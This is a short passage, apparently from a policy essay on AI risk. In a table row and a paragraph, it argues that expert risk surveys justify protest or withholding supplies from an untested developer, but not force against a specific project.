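| Force | Near certainty that a particular project will soon cause mass death and that nothing milder can stop it | Deaths that nobody can reverse, and possibly a nuclear war |

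The surveys justify protest and could support a request for an advisory opinion. They might also justify withholding supplies from a developer that refused any outside testing, since the refusal would be evidence of poor safeguards. More surveys could not justify force, even if the average estimate rose to 50%, because they measure what experts think of AI in general. A government considering an attack would need to know what the particular project was about to do.
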